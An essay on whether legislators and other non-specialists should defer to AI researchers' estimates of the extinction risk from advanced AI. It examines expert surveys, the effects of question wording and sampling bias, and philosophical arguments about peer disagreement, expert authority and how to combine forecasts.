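# Whether to defer to experts on the risks of advanced AI or re-examine their forecasts

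## What experts say about AI risk, and what it means to defer to them

Researchers disagree about how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Many of them estimate the probability, informally called their p(doom), and experts' figures run from under 0.1% to near certainty. Legislators, officials and voters still have to decide what to do about AI, though most of them can't check the reasoning behind the figures. How far non-specialists should defer to experts is partly a philosophical question and partly a question of how good the forecasts are.

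The problem became practical for many people in September 2026, when several employees of AI companies spoke publicly about the danger. The L.A. Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), reported one estimate from inside Anthropic of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within ten years, and added that policymakers from Washington to Sacramento were hurrying to write new rules. A state legislator who reads that might then meet a professor who puts the chance at 0.1%. Even very burdensome restrictions seem worthwhile if the risk is 10%, but at 0.1% the legislator would have to weigh them against the state's other priorities, though a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction is still a serious risk.

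### The basic terms

A medical example can explain most of the terms used here. A patient with a bad hip asks two surgeons how likely a serious complication is if she has the operation. One says 5% and the other says 30%. From the leaflets and few papers she has read, she would have guessed 10%. That guess is her *independent impression*, what she would believe from the evidence and arguments without counting what others believe. The surgeons' opinions are also evidence, and after considering them she may settle on 15%, which is her *all-things-considered view*. All these numbers are *credences*, degrees of belief stated as probabilities. She shows *deference* when she lets the surgeons' judgment replace or outweigh her own.

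The surgeons are *domain experts*, people with specialist knowledge of the subject, whatever their record at forecasting. If they are equally well informed and reason equally well, they are also *epistemic peers*, so neither has an obvious reason to discount the other's view when they disagree. The patient can still ask how often each surgeon's past predictions came true. A surgeon has good *calibration* if, among the patients to whom he gave a 10% chance of complications, about one in ten had them. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a proven record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, who may know no medicine. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had superforecasters and domain experts work on the same questions about AI. The legislator can't directly check anyone's record at predicting AI catastrophes, because nobody has a list of past ones to score the predictions against.

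The difference between the two kinds of belief matters when people pool opinions. If ten researchers each report an all-things-considered view that they have already shifted towards a famous colleague's, averaging the ten views counts the colleague's opinion many times. People who survey AI researchers generally ask how probable an outcome is without specifying which kind of belief to report.

### The surveys

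The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the third round, from October 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They reached 18,459 working email addresses for people who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) answered.

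Nearly everyone then got two questions about the worst outcomes. In one, respondents had to imagine that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The other was directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in one of three randomly assigned wordings.

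The fourth round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (about 10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 1,489 answers to the three wordings of the extinction question had a mean of 18.2%. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18%.

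A much smaller group gives much higher estimates. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk research, the organisers asked attendees for theirs, and 59 agreed to make their answers public.

| Survey and question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023: future AI causes extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
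| October 2023: the same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| October 2023: the same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| October 2023: "extremely bad" long-run effect of human-level AI | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| December 2024: future AI causes extinction or similar | part of 1,489 | 10% | 18.3% |
| February 2026, AI safety leaders: extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |

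The mean is well above the median on every line because a minority of respondents give very high numbers. So a legislator who wants to adopt "the expert view" from the first line has to choose between the median of 5% and the mean of 16%, even if they trust the survey.

The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 can also make the shift in opinion look larger than it was. Respondents seem to favour round numbers, so the median stays at 5% until half the sample answers 10% or more, and then jumps to 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In December 2024, according to Portfolio, 51% did, and 26% gave at least 25%. The mean on the general question rose modestly, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

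### How much the wording matters

A catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control AI is one kind of AI-caused catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than AI-caused catastrophe in general. Yet in 2023, respondents who were asked the narrower question gave a median of 10%, while those asked the broader one gave 5%. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. But the versions were assigned at random, so the wording is the most likely cause of the difference. Naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to picture.

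In the same survey, the wording of questions had a larger effect on forecasts about timing. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The pooled forecasts put a 50% chance on this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues take such gaps as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and say that even aggregate answers to a particular question may be unreliable.

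Grace and colleagues also cite a more extreme case from Karger and colleagues (2023), who found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. People who first saw example odds of other rare events gave far lower numbers. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers could show a similar effect to some degree, but that quantitative training might reduce it. They also point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't settle whether a respondent who answered 5% would have answered 0.5% after seeing a list of rare events.

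### Who answered, and who didn't

The 2023 survey results drew criticism, including a Scientific American article headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One concern is that 85% of the people contacted didn't reply, so researchers worried about AI may be overrepresented among those who did. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to estimate the size of this effect in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results. Roughly 40% of respondents gave extinction or something as bad at least a 10% chance. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer as unconcerned ones, the true share would be about 20%, which he called a significant revision. (If the true share is *p*, the share among respondents is 3*p* / (3*p* + 1 − *p*), which comes to 40% when *p* is 18%.)

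Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people couldn't have known that extinction would come up. Of those who answered any question, 95% finished the survey. Even if the least concerned 5% had dropped out, and the least concerned 5% of the rest had skipped the second extinction question, the true medians would be the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, which are both still 5%. Grace also responds to the suspicion that the survey serves its funders, saying that money for this work has been easy to find and that much of it went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

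Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who said they had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median risk was also 5%. A higher response rate among concerned researchers can't explain that. I think the median withstands this objection, but the mean and the share of high answers are less secure, because respondents who had thought more about the subject did give higher numbers.

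That defence weakens the case for deferring to the survey. If people who have barely considered the subject give the same median as the whole sample, then much of the 5% reflects quick guesses by people who know machine learning but have reasoned little about catastrophe. The safety leaders have thought about the risk for years, but many of them entered the field because they already believed it was large, so their median of 25% partly reflects who chooses the work.

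Other gaps in the sample could bias the results in different directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts says that its latest survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. That could matter a good deal, because when Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, they found that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI capabilities than those at the leading companies.

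Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which thousands of researchers answered in their own words and the team sorted the answers by hand. Most of the concerns were more immediate and social than extinction. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because someone can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still write about disinformation when asked what worries them. In AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on the list.

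### What the answers take for granted

A probability of catastrophe means little without a time frame, and many publicly quoted estimates lack one. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three estimates from current and former laboratory staff: more than 10% within a decade, about 50% with no stated period, and a reported 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Readers would have to guess the missing details to rank these by pessimism.

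The condition attached to the 70% raises a harder problem, because a forecast of catastrophe usually includes a forecast of what governments will do. If *q* is the chance that governments act effectively, *a* is the risk if they do and *b* is the risk if they don't, the overall risk is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. Two researchers could both answer 5% for different reasons. The first thinks the risk is 1% with effective rules and 21% without them, and is 80% confident that the rules will come: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. The second thinks the risk is 5% whatever governments do. These forecasts have opposite implications for a legislator, because effective rules cut the risk by 20 percentage points on the first view and don't change it on the second. If legislators take the first researcher's 5% as a reason to relax, effective rules become less likely and, by that researcher's own estimates, the risk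 rises toward 21%.

Experts' risk estimates can change a lot depending on the mitigations they assume. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study (a survey in several rounds, in which experts can revise their answers) where 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI over five years. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes under business as usual, but only five with pragmatic mitigations. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction, so the figures don't carry over to p(doom). The same people answered under both assumptions, so who took part is unlikely to explain the difference.

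AI Impacts asks about extinction without specifying future policy, so respondents must make their own assumptions about it. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the general version of the question, but told them to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 people fell in the 40–60% band. Kestin and Soares say the added instruction may have raised the answers, but these people had also chosen to attend the talk, so it is unknown how much of the difference from AI Impacts' results is due to the instruction.

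Forecasters don't agree about the policy response either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, those who expected early government restrictions saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected later restrictions argued that such voluntary restraint substitutes for government action. Two forecasters could therefore agree entirely about the technology and still give different risk estimates because they expect governments to respond differently.

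### What a non-specialist can do with this

AI Impacts describes its numbers as rough estimates, better treated as a reason for urgent study than as exact inputs to a decision. It argues that they still refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. It adds that policymakers can't avoid guessing, since any decision about whether to regulate already depends on a guess about the future. This seems right, and most of the objections above don't undermine it. Even if question wording or a skewed sample affected the results, it is implausible that almost all AI researchers consider the risk negligible. But the surveys can't support a choice between 5% and 10%, or between 5% and 1%.

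Some experts think too little is known to estimate the risk at all. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that some respondents took this view when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%, and others called it low. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind current AI, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it.

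People who have considered the legislator's position give her four kinds of advice. Some tell her to defer to the balance of expert opinion, because her own reading of the arguments is likely to be worse than the experts' combined judgment. Others tell her to examine the arguments herself, because the experts disagree too much and have too little relevant track record for her to rely on their forecasts alone. A third group tells her to identify reliable experts by outward signs, such as their track record or what they stand to gain, so that she doesn't have to judge the technical case. A fourth tells her to stop waiting for a trustworthy probability and choose policies that make sense across the whole range of expert estimates.

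## The case for deferring to the balance of expert opinion

Gregory Lewis, a former doctor who moved into research on catastrophic biological risks, gives the strongest version of the advice to defer. He argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that people should set almost all their credences by the balance of opinion among their epistemic peers and superiors, and that a person's own conviction should count for no more than one other peer's. Lewis would have the legislator find the group most likely to know the answer and believe whatever its members agree on. If they don't agree, she should have little confidence in any answer, however convincing she finds one side.

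This advice applies to her all-things-considered view. She can still form an independent impression and argue for it, as long as she remembers that the experts are more likely to be right.

Mild forms of this advice are hard to dispute. Someone who thinks the bins go out on Thursday but sees a bin outside every neighbour's house on Tuesday has probably got the day wrong. Lewis goes much further by applying the advice to questions that people have studied carefully and feel sure about.

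### Why equals should split the difference

Lewis starts with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They have told each other everything they noticed about one tree, but Adam still thinks there's an 80% chance that it's an oak, while Beatrice thinks there's a 40% chance. An outsider who knows nothing about trees, but knows the two are equals, has no reason to favour either and should say 60%. If Adam and Beatrice had the same disagreement about 10,000 trees, the outsider would make smaller errors by averaging their estimates each time than by leaning towards one of them. Adam and Beatrice know they are equals, so they should both say 60% too.

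Lewis argues that splitting the difference still uses what Adam knows about the tree, because his 80% already summarises that knowledge. If Adam then moved back towards 80% because the leaves look so much like oak leaves, he would be counting the leaves twice.

Lewis and Oliver Habryka, who designs online discussion platforms, debated this in 2018. Lewis asked the audience to imagine someone who spends two hours searching online and concludes that Iraq has no chemical weapons. He argued that this should barely affect anyone else's view, because thousands of people have opinions on the question and some have studied it for years. It shouldn't affect the searcher's own view much either, he said, since it's the same evidence whoever did the searching. Habryka answered that he often knows how his friends reason and rarely knows how a professor of international relations does, so a friend's opinion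 can deserve more weight. Lewis said he would accept that if the friends had a public record of accurate predictions, but he hadn't seen one.

Philosophers had been discussing similar cases for over a decade. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes two friends who work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Christensen thinks each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

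Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that people should not favour their own answers over those of someone they consider an equally good judge. In his example, two friends consider themselves equally good at judging close finishes between two horses, and they watch a long series of races without seeing the official results. If one of them takes herself to be 70% likely to be right whenever they disagree, then after 100 disagreements she would think she had been right about 70 times and her friend about 30. She would conclude that she was the better judge. Elga calls it absurd to reach this conclusion without checking any results, and infers that she should have given her friend's answers equal weight from the start.

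One of the two friends may still have judged the evidence correctly. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued that she can reasonably keep her conclusion because her reasons are better. Christensen replies with the example of a diner who gets $43 while 17 expert mental calculators all get $45. It would be irrational for him to stay fully confident, even if he happened to be right this time. The calculators' answers are evidence that he made a mistake, and it can be reasonable to follow evidence that turns out to be misleading. The same goes for a legislator who has reasoned correctly about AI. She can't confirm that she is right just by rechecking her reasoning, because she would probably repeat any mistake she had made.

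### What more experts add

Lewis compares opinions to readings from a bad thermometer. One reading may be well off, but the average of many is usually close. The average guess at the number of sweets in a jar also tends to beat nearly every individual guess. If the guesses scatter around the true number and their errors are independent, averaging *n* guesses divides the typical error by √*n*, so ten guesses cut it to about a third and a hundred to a tenth. Forecasting researchers have also measured gains from averaging answers to real questions.

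Giving peers' opinions equal weight leaves very little room for an individual's own. Elga considers someone who has thought carefully about a question and has 99 peers who have done the same. He accepts that her own assessment should count for only one part in a hundred, strange as that seems, because many independent opinions together are strong evidence. If each of 99 people has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

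The errors of AI researchers are unlikely to be independent. Many of them have read the same papers and heard the same arguments. Let *s*² be the error variance of each expert's forecast (its average squared error, assuming that forecasts are right on average), and let *r* be the correlation between any two experts' errors. The variance of the average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

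[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the second term in the last bracket shrinks towards zero but the first stays, so averaging removes the part of the error that differs between experts and leaves the part they share. The table gives the variance of the average as a fraction of a single expert's variance. In its last line, *n* is the number of people who answered the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

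| Number of experts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.505 |
| 2,778 | 0.0004 | 0.100 | 0.5002 |

If the correlation between experts' errors, *r*, is 0.5, averaging any number of forecasts can at most halve the variance of a single forecast's error, which averaging two independent forecasts would also do. The typical error falls by at most 29%. Nobody can measure *r* for forecasts of AI catastrophe, since there are no past catastrophes to compare them with. A large sample is therefore weak evidence that the average is accurate.

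The formula can also give the legislator's opinion more weight than one among thousands. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and her errors are typically twice as large as an expert's but independent of the experts' errors. The most accurate combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. Her variance is 4*s*² and that of a very large group of experts is 0.5*s*², so she should give her own impression a weight of about 11%. Lewis could accept this, because any equally independent outsider would deserve the same weight. But it's doubtful that her errors are independent. If she learned about AI risk from articles that quote these experts, she probably shares many of their mistakes.

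### When the expert knows more

Most legislators aren't the peers of AI researchers on questions about AI. Lewis compares a non-specialist with a sundial and an expert with an atomic clock. Someone who has read the clock wouldn't adjust its time towards the sundial's, and by this analogy a legislator who knows the experts' view shouldn't adjust it towards their own.

Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, traces the idea of deferring to experts through several philosophers before arguing against part of it. John Hardwig wrote in 1985 that for a layperson facing an expert, "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Linda Zagzebski developed a theory of how this can be rational, in which a layperson may conscientiously judge that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working the question out herself. The authority's belief then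 gives her a reason that replaces her own reasons. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light. The driver still knows she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh that against the light.

The main argument for letting an authority's opinion replace one's own reasons, instead of weighing it against them, comes from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. A layperson who only gives the authority's opinion extra weight will still overrule the authority in some cases, and in those cases she will err at her own higher rate. Zagzebski adds evidence from experiments in which subjects guess whether a light will flash red or green. The light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

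Lackey thinks this argument proves less than it seems to. Someone who follows an authority except when she is certain the authority is wrong will do better than someone who always follows it. Zagzebski accepts that a patient can take a prescription of 4,000 pills an hour as a sign that the doctor is no authority. But the patient can only recognise the advice as absurd by comparing it with other things she knows, and Lackey points out that this is just weighing evidence. Lackey also asks what a layperson should do when two authorities disagree. If each authority's word replaces her other reasons, she has no basis for choosing between them. A legislator who hears 0.1% from one qualified researcher and 10% from another is in this position, so Zagzebski's model can't help her much with AI.

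Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers. An adviser's opinion is evidence to weigh with everything else, as jurors weigh the testimony of experts for the prosecution and the defence. Hardwig's work suggests the objection that a complete novice has nothing to weigh the testimony against. Lackey replies that the novice can still have evidence of the expert's reliability, which may justify giving the testimony enough weight to settle the question. She adds that laypeople can tell which experts explain things clearly and answer challenges well. That should help a legislator understand the dispute, but it's less useful for choosing between two probabilities, because a person can explain a wrong forecast clearly.

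Elga offers a more exact way to defer to someone while using information that they lack. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, but doesn't know that someone has been secretly seeding the clouds. The person seeding them shouldn't adopt the 5%. He should adopt the probability that the forecaster would give if she knew about the seeding. If *P* is his credence, *P*′ the forecaster's, *H* the event and *X* his extra information, the rule is:

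*P*(*H* | the forecaster has *P*′) = *P*′(*H* | *X*)

The same kind of deference works for the researcher whose 5% estimate assumed that effective AI rules were likely. A legislator who knows the rules have no chance of passing should defer to his estimate for a world without them, which was 21%. Since she may know more than experts do about which policies are likely, she should ask them for forecasts under particular policies. Elga thinks even this kind of deference should have limits, because if the forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, we should conclude that something had gone wrong with the forecaster.

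### Which number to defer to

A legislator who has decided to defer still needs a way to combine the experts' numbers. Suppose four equally qualified experts put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 15.3% and the median is 5.5%. A third method converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and takes the geometric mean of the four odds (the fourth root of their product). The result is about 0.033, which corresponds to a probability of 3.2%.

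These methods respond differently when one expert changes their mind:

| Method | Original estimates | Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | Highest rises from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.3% | 15.3% | 25.3% |
| Median | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 0.6% | 5.3% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates. It's the right choice if the legislator thinks one of the four experts has the correct probability but has no idea which one. The geometric mean of odds treats the gap between 0.1% and 1% as about as large as the gap between 1% and 10%, so one very confident sceptic can lower it a lot. The median ignores how extreme the outer estimates are.

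Lewis's oak tree example uses the mean, but he concedes in a note that simple averaging isn't exactly right and that how best to combine opinions is an open problem. He repeats an example from Hal Finney in which averaging fails. Someone flips two coins and shows a different coin to each of two people, who must estimate the chance that both are heads. Each sees heads and says 50%. Anyone who saw tails would have said 0%, so after hearing each other's estimates they both know the answer is 100%, but the average is still 50%. When experts have different evidence, the best combined estimate can lie outside the range of their individual estimates.

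Deferring to the experts doesn't give the legislator a single number. In this example, the highest result is almost five times the lowest. But all three methods give at least 3%, and a 3% chance of an existential catastrophe is an enormous risk, so for some decisions the legislator may not need to settle which method is best.

### Many philosophers reject this view

Deference seems to undermine itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes peers who disagree should split the difference. Anyone who does believe it should therefore become less confident in it on learning that some of their peers don't. Lewis admits that only a minority of epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, hold views like his.

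*Epistemic modesty*, a 2017 blog post that independently makes the symmetry argument, describes a related problem. A reasoner who accepts that her method might be flawed will adopt a slightly less confident one. But that method might be flawed too, so she has to adjust again and could end up believing almost nothing.

Lewis replies that many of his opponents claim only that people are entitled to hold firm, not that doing so makes them more accurate. He also notes that other theories about uncertainty run into trouble when applied to themselves. His own solution, which he calls inelegant, is to be modest about everything except the rules of modesty. Christensen has a similar difficulty. He told 3:16 AM, a philosophy site, that he is less confident in splitting the difference than he would be if all excellent epistemologists endorsed it, but probably more confident than the view itself allows.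 *More hope for conciliationism* argues that if people should change their beliefs at all in response to evidence that their thinking may be flawed, it likely follows that they should move towards their peers' views.

Lewis's exemption does look arbitrary, and it makes his strongest claims hard to accept as a general theory of belief. That problem matters less to the legislator. The outsider in the oak example would make smaller errors over 10,000 trees whatever philosophers thought of the method, and the legislator can use it for the same reason.

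### Experts who have already deferred

A more practical problem is that some opinions already include other people's. In another of Lewis's examples, Adam's independent impression is 80%, while Beatrice and a third person, Charlie, each have an impression of 40%. Beatrice hears Adam's view and moves to 60%. Charlie then averages Adam's 80%, Beatrice's 60% and his own 40%, and gets 60%. The average of the three independent impressions is only 53%, but Charlie has counted Adam's one and a half times because Beatrice's 60% already included it.

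In a large field, this could produce a consensus that few people would have reached on their own. Habryka compares it to a stampede, in which everyone runs because everyone else is running. When experts defer to each other, *r* in the formula rises, so their agreement becomes weaker evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a test for whether one expert's agreement with another is independent enough to count as extra evidence.

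As a remedy, Lewis proposes that people report their independent impressions, or both kinds of belief, and do the averaging privately. This would work if experts did it, but surveys of AI researchers generally don't separate the two. The legislator can at least ask the experts who testify before her what they would think if they ignored their colleagues' opinions.

The same distinction explains how a field can still make discoveries if everyone defers. Researchers can develop theories that they think are probably wrong, because the field benefits when people explore different possibilities. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own models but thinks that if he were made dictator he should carry out the policy that most economists favour. Researchers can act on their own impressions because little harm follows if they are wrong, whereas a legislator's mistakes affect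 everyone who lives under the law.

### When there is no consensus

Lewis's advice is most useful when experts agree, and on AI risk they don't. He accepts that in a field this divided, modesty offers only "a counsel of despair". Christensen thinks that disagreement is common where evidence is scarce or people respond to it badly, and that people in such fields should be less confident in their views. Some philosophers, including Peter van Inwagen, find this hard to accept, because it would leave people without firm views on politics, religion or philosophy.

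Elga argues that disagreement rarely requires people to give up so much. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether humans have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as herself about abortion. Since she doesn't consider Beth a peer on this subject, she needn't give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own.

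AI researchers could say something similar. A researcher who expects catastrophe may also disagree with a sceptic about how soon powerful systems will arrive and how hard they will be to control, so neither has to treat the other as a peer. But a legislator with no settled views on these questions has no such grounds for dismissing either researcher. She is closer to the outsider in the oak example, so she has more reason than the researchers do to adopt a view between the two.

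The legislator might instead decide that the experts are too divided or too biased to follow, and work out the answer herself. Lewis asks anyone who does this, "How are you better?" She has probably thought about catastrophe even less than the surveyed experts have, and she has biases of her own. If specialists still disagree after years of work, she is unlikely to work out in a few months which of them is right.

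### Choosing the experts

Lewis's hardest problem is deciding whose opinions to count. Lewis supposes that if someone had asked in the early 1940s whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful were coming, experts on explosives would generally have said no, while Manhattan Project physicists would have said yes. A person who wanted to defer would first have had to decide whether the question was about explosives or physics, which would have required some understanding of both.

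For AI, the choice of group matters a lot, because the safety leaders' median estimate was five times that of the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2023. Lewis admits that people deciding which group to trust can easily adjust the weights until they get the answer they wanted.

He suggests checking whether members of one group changed their minds after talking to the other. If explosives experts who met the physicists came to agree with them, that would be a good reason to trust the physicists. One could also look at what a third party with access to both groups decided. The American and German governments, for example, acted on the physicists' view. There is a little evidence of the first kind about AI, since survey respondents who had thought more about the risk tended to give higher estimates. But this doesn't show that thinking about the risk raised their estimates, because people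 who were already worried may have chosen to think about it more.

Lewis also considers a compromise in which people use their own reasoning to divide a question into parts and then defer on each part. His example is astronomers who dismissed space travel. They agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but had no expertise on whether a rocket could produce it. A legislator could similarly ask machine learning researchers how quickly AI capabilities will grow, security specialists whether companies could contain a system that misbehaved, and political scientists how governments would respond. This seems more promising than deferring to a single overall probability. But the legislator can't divide up the question without learning how the arguments about AI risk fit together, which takes much of the independent study that deference was supposed to spare her.

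## The case for examining the arguments yourself

AI researchers publish reasons as well as probabilities, and a legislator who adopts only the probabilities ignores the reasons. People who tell her to examine the arguments herself usually still want her to consider what the experts say. They think she can learn more from a researcher's argument than from his number, and that she will sometimes be able to see where the argument fails.

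### Evidence after a disagreement

The philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks that when two friends disagree, one can keep her conclusion if her reasons are better. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he argues that learning what a peer believes adds to a person's evidence but doesn't cancel the evidence she already had, so what she should believe depends on both.

Suppose two legislative aides misread the same safety documents, which support a 30% chance of a serious accident. One says 70%, the other says 90%, and after talking they settle on 80%. On Kelly's view, averaging their mistakes doesn't make 80% reasonable, because the documents still support 30%.

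Someone who favours deference can answer that this doesn't help the aides, since each of them thinks she has read the documents correctly. Kelly also accepts that when enough independent peers agree, their opinions can outweigh the original evidence. So he can agree that a diner should abandon his answer when 17 expert calculators reject it. But AI experts disagree widely. Their estimates run from 0.1% to near certainty, so their opinions are a much weaker guide and the original evidence matters more.

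### Fields with bad incentives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed many of the early arguments that AI could kill everyone, defends independent judgment in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argues that an outsider rarely spots a badly mispriced share in a large company, because anyone who did could profit by trading on it, and the trading would correct the price. Many other institutions have no such mechanism. Decision-makers may gain nothing from being right, or people who know better may be unable to prove it to them. Sometimes everyone would have to change at once, and nobody benefits from going first.

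One of Yudkowsky's examples is the Bank of Japan. He came to believe that its monetary policy was far too tight, although he isn't an economist and the bank employs many. He had read economists who argued this, and he noticed that the bank's officials wouldn't get rich by correcting the mistake. Japan's growth improved after the bank loosened its policy in 2013, which he takes as confirmation, though a country's growth has many causes. A smaller example is his partner's winter depression, which ordinary light boxes didn't relieve. He could find no study of much brighter light, so they filled their home with LED bulbs, and she got better.

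The light bulbs were cheap to try, and the result was visible within weeks. Yudkowsky recommends such experiments, along with bets, as a check on people who trust their own judgment too much. A legislator can't test her view of the extinction risk from AI this way.

His method also helps her less in judging whether the experts' estimates are too high or too low. Researchers who estimate the risk get almost no reward for accuracy, so she has some reason to distrust their figures. But AI companies gain when the public thinks their products are safe, and organisations that study catastrophe gain when the public thinks it likely. She could raise the estimates to correct for the companies' incentive or lower them to correct for the organisations'. To know which bias is larger, she would need to look at the arguments anyway.

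### Demoting an expert who reasons badly

John Halstead, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, takes a position between Kelly's and Lewis's. He agrees that the views of experts should weigh heavily, but thinks that a person may use the arguments on a question to decide whose views to count. Under strict modesty, she may choose her experts only by their general ability and knowledge, and must then stick with them whatever they say on the question.

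In Halstead's example, someone picks Geoff and Hilda as equally good judges of whether sleeping pills work, and Geoff then makes homeopathic arguments about the pills. Everyone agrees that the person choosing could have excluded Geoff at the start if he had used homeopathic arguments about other medicines. Halstead sees no reason why that person should have to ignore the same mistake when it is about the pills.

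Halstead argues that her reason for demoting Geoff is that homeopathy is unscientific, not that she believes it is. On this view, she isn't favouring her own opinion just because it's hers, though it may look that way. She agrees that she shouldn't demote him in an imagined case where she is wrong about homeopathy.

A more practical worry is that cranks can also use this permission to dismiss experts. A mercantilist, who thinks a country gets rich by exporting more than it imports, could dismiss every trade economist for reasoning badly. Halstead blames the mercantilist's poor reasoning rather than the principle. That's logically fair, but the mercantilist doesn't know that his reasoning is poor. The permission is only safe for people who can tell a real flaw from an argument they dislike, and a legislator needs some evidence that she is one of them.

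In 2023, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, learned that domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had given 3% and superforecasters 0.4%. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he admitted that his usual excuses for disagreeing with experts didn't apply, since the participants had good incentives and many had excellent records. But one superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, had reported that many of his colleagues in the tournament suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and that one thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causes. Alexander had heard these arguments before and found them weak. He lowered his estimate only to 20–25%.

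Alexander was judging the participants' reasoning from McCluskey's account alone, and McCluskey was more worried about AI than most of them. Alexander therefore had much weaker grounds for discounting the superforecasters than the listener had for discounting Geoff, whose arguments she heard herself.

### What a group gains

A group can do worse when its members defer, even if each member would do better by deferring. In the earlier example, 99 people answered a yes-or-no question independently. Each was right 60% of the time, and the majority was right about 98% of the time.

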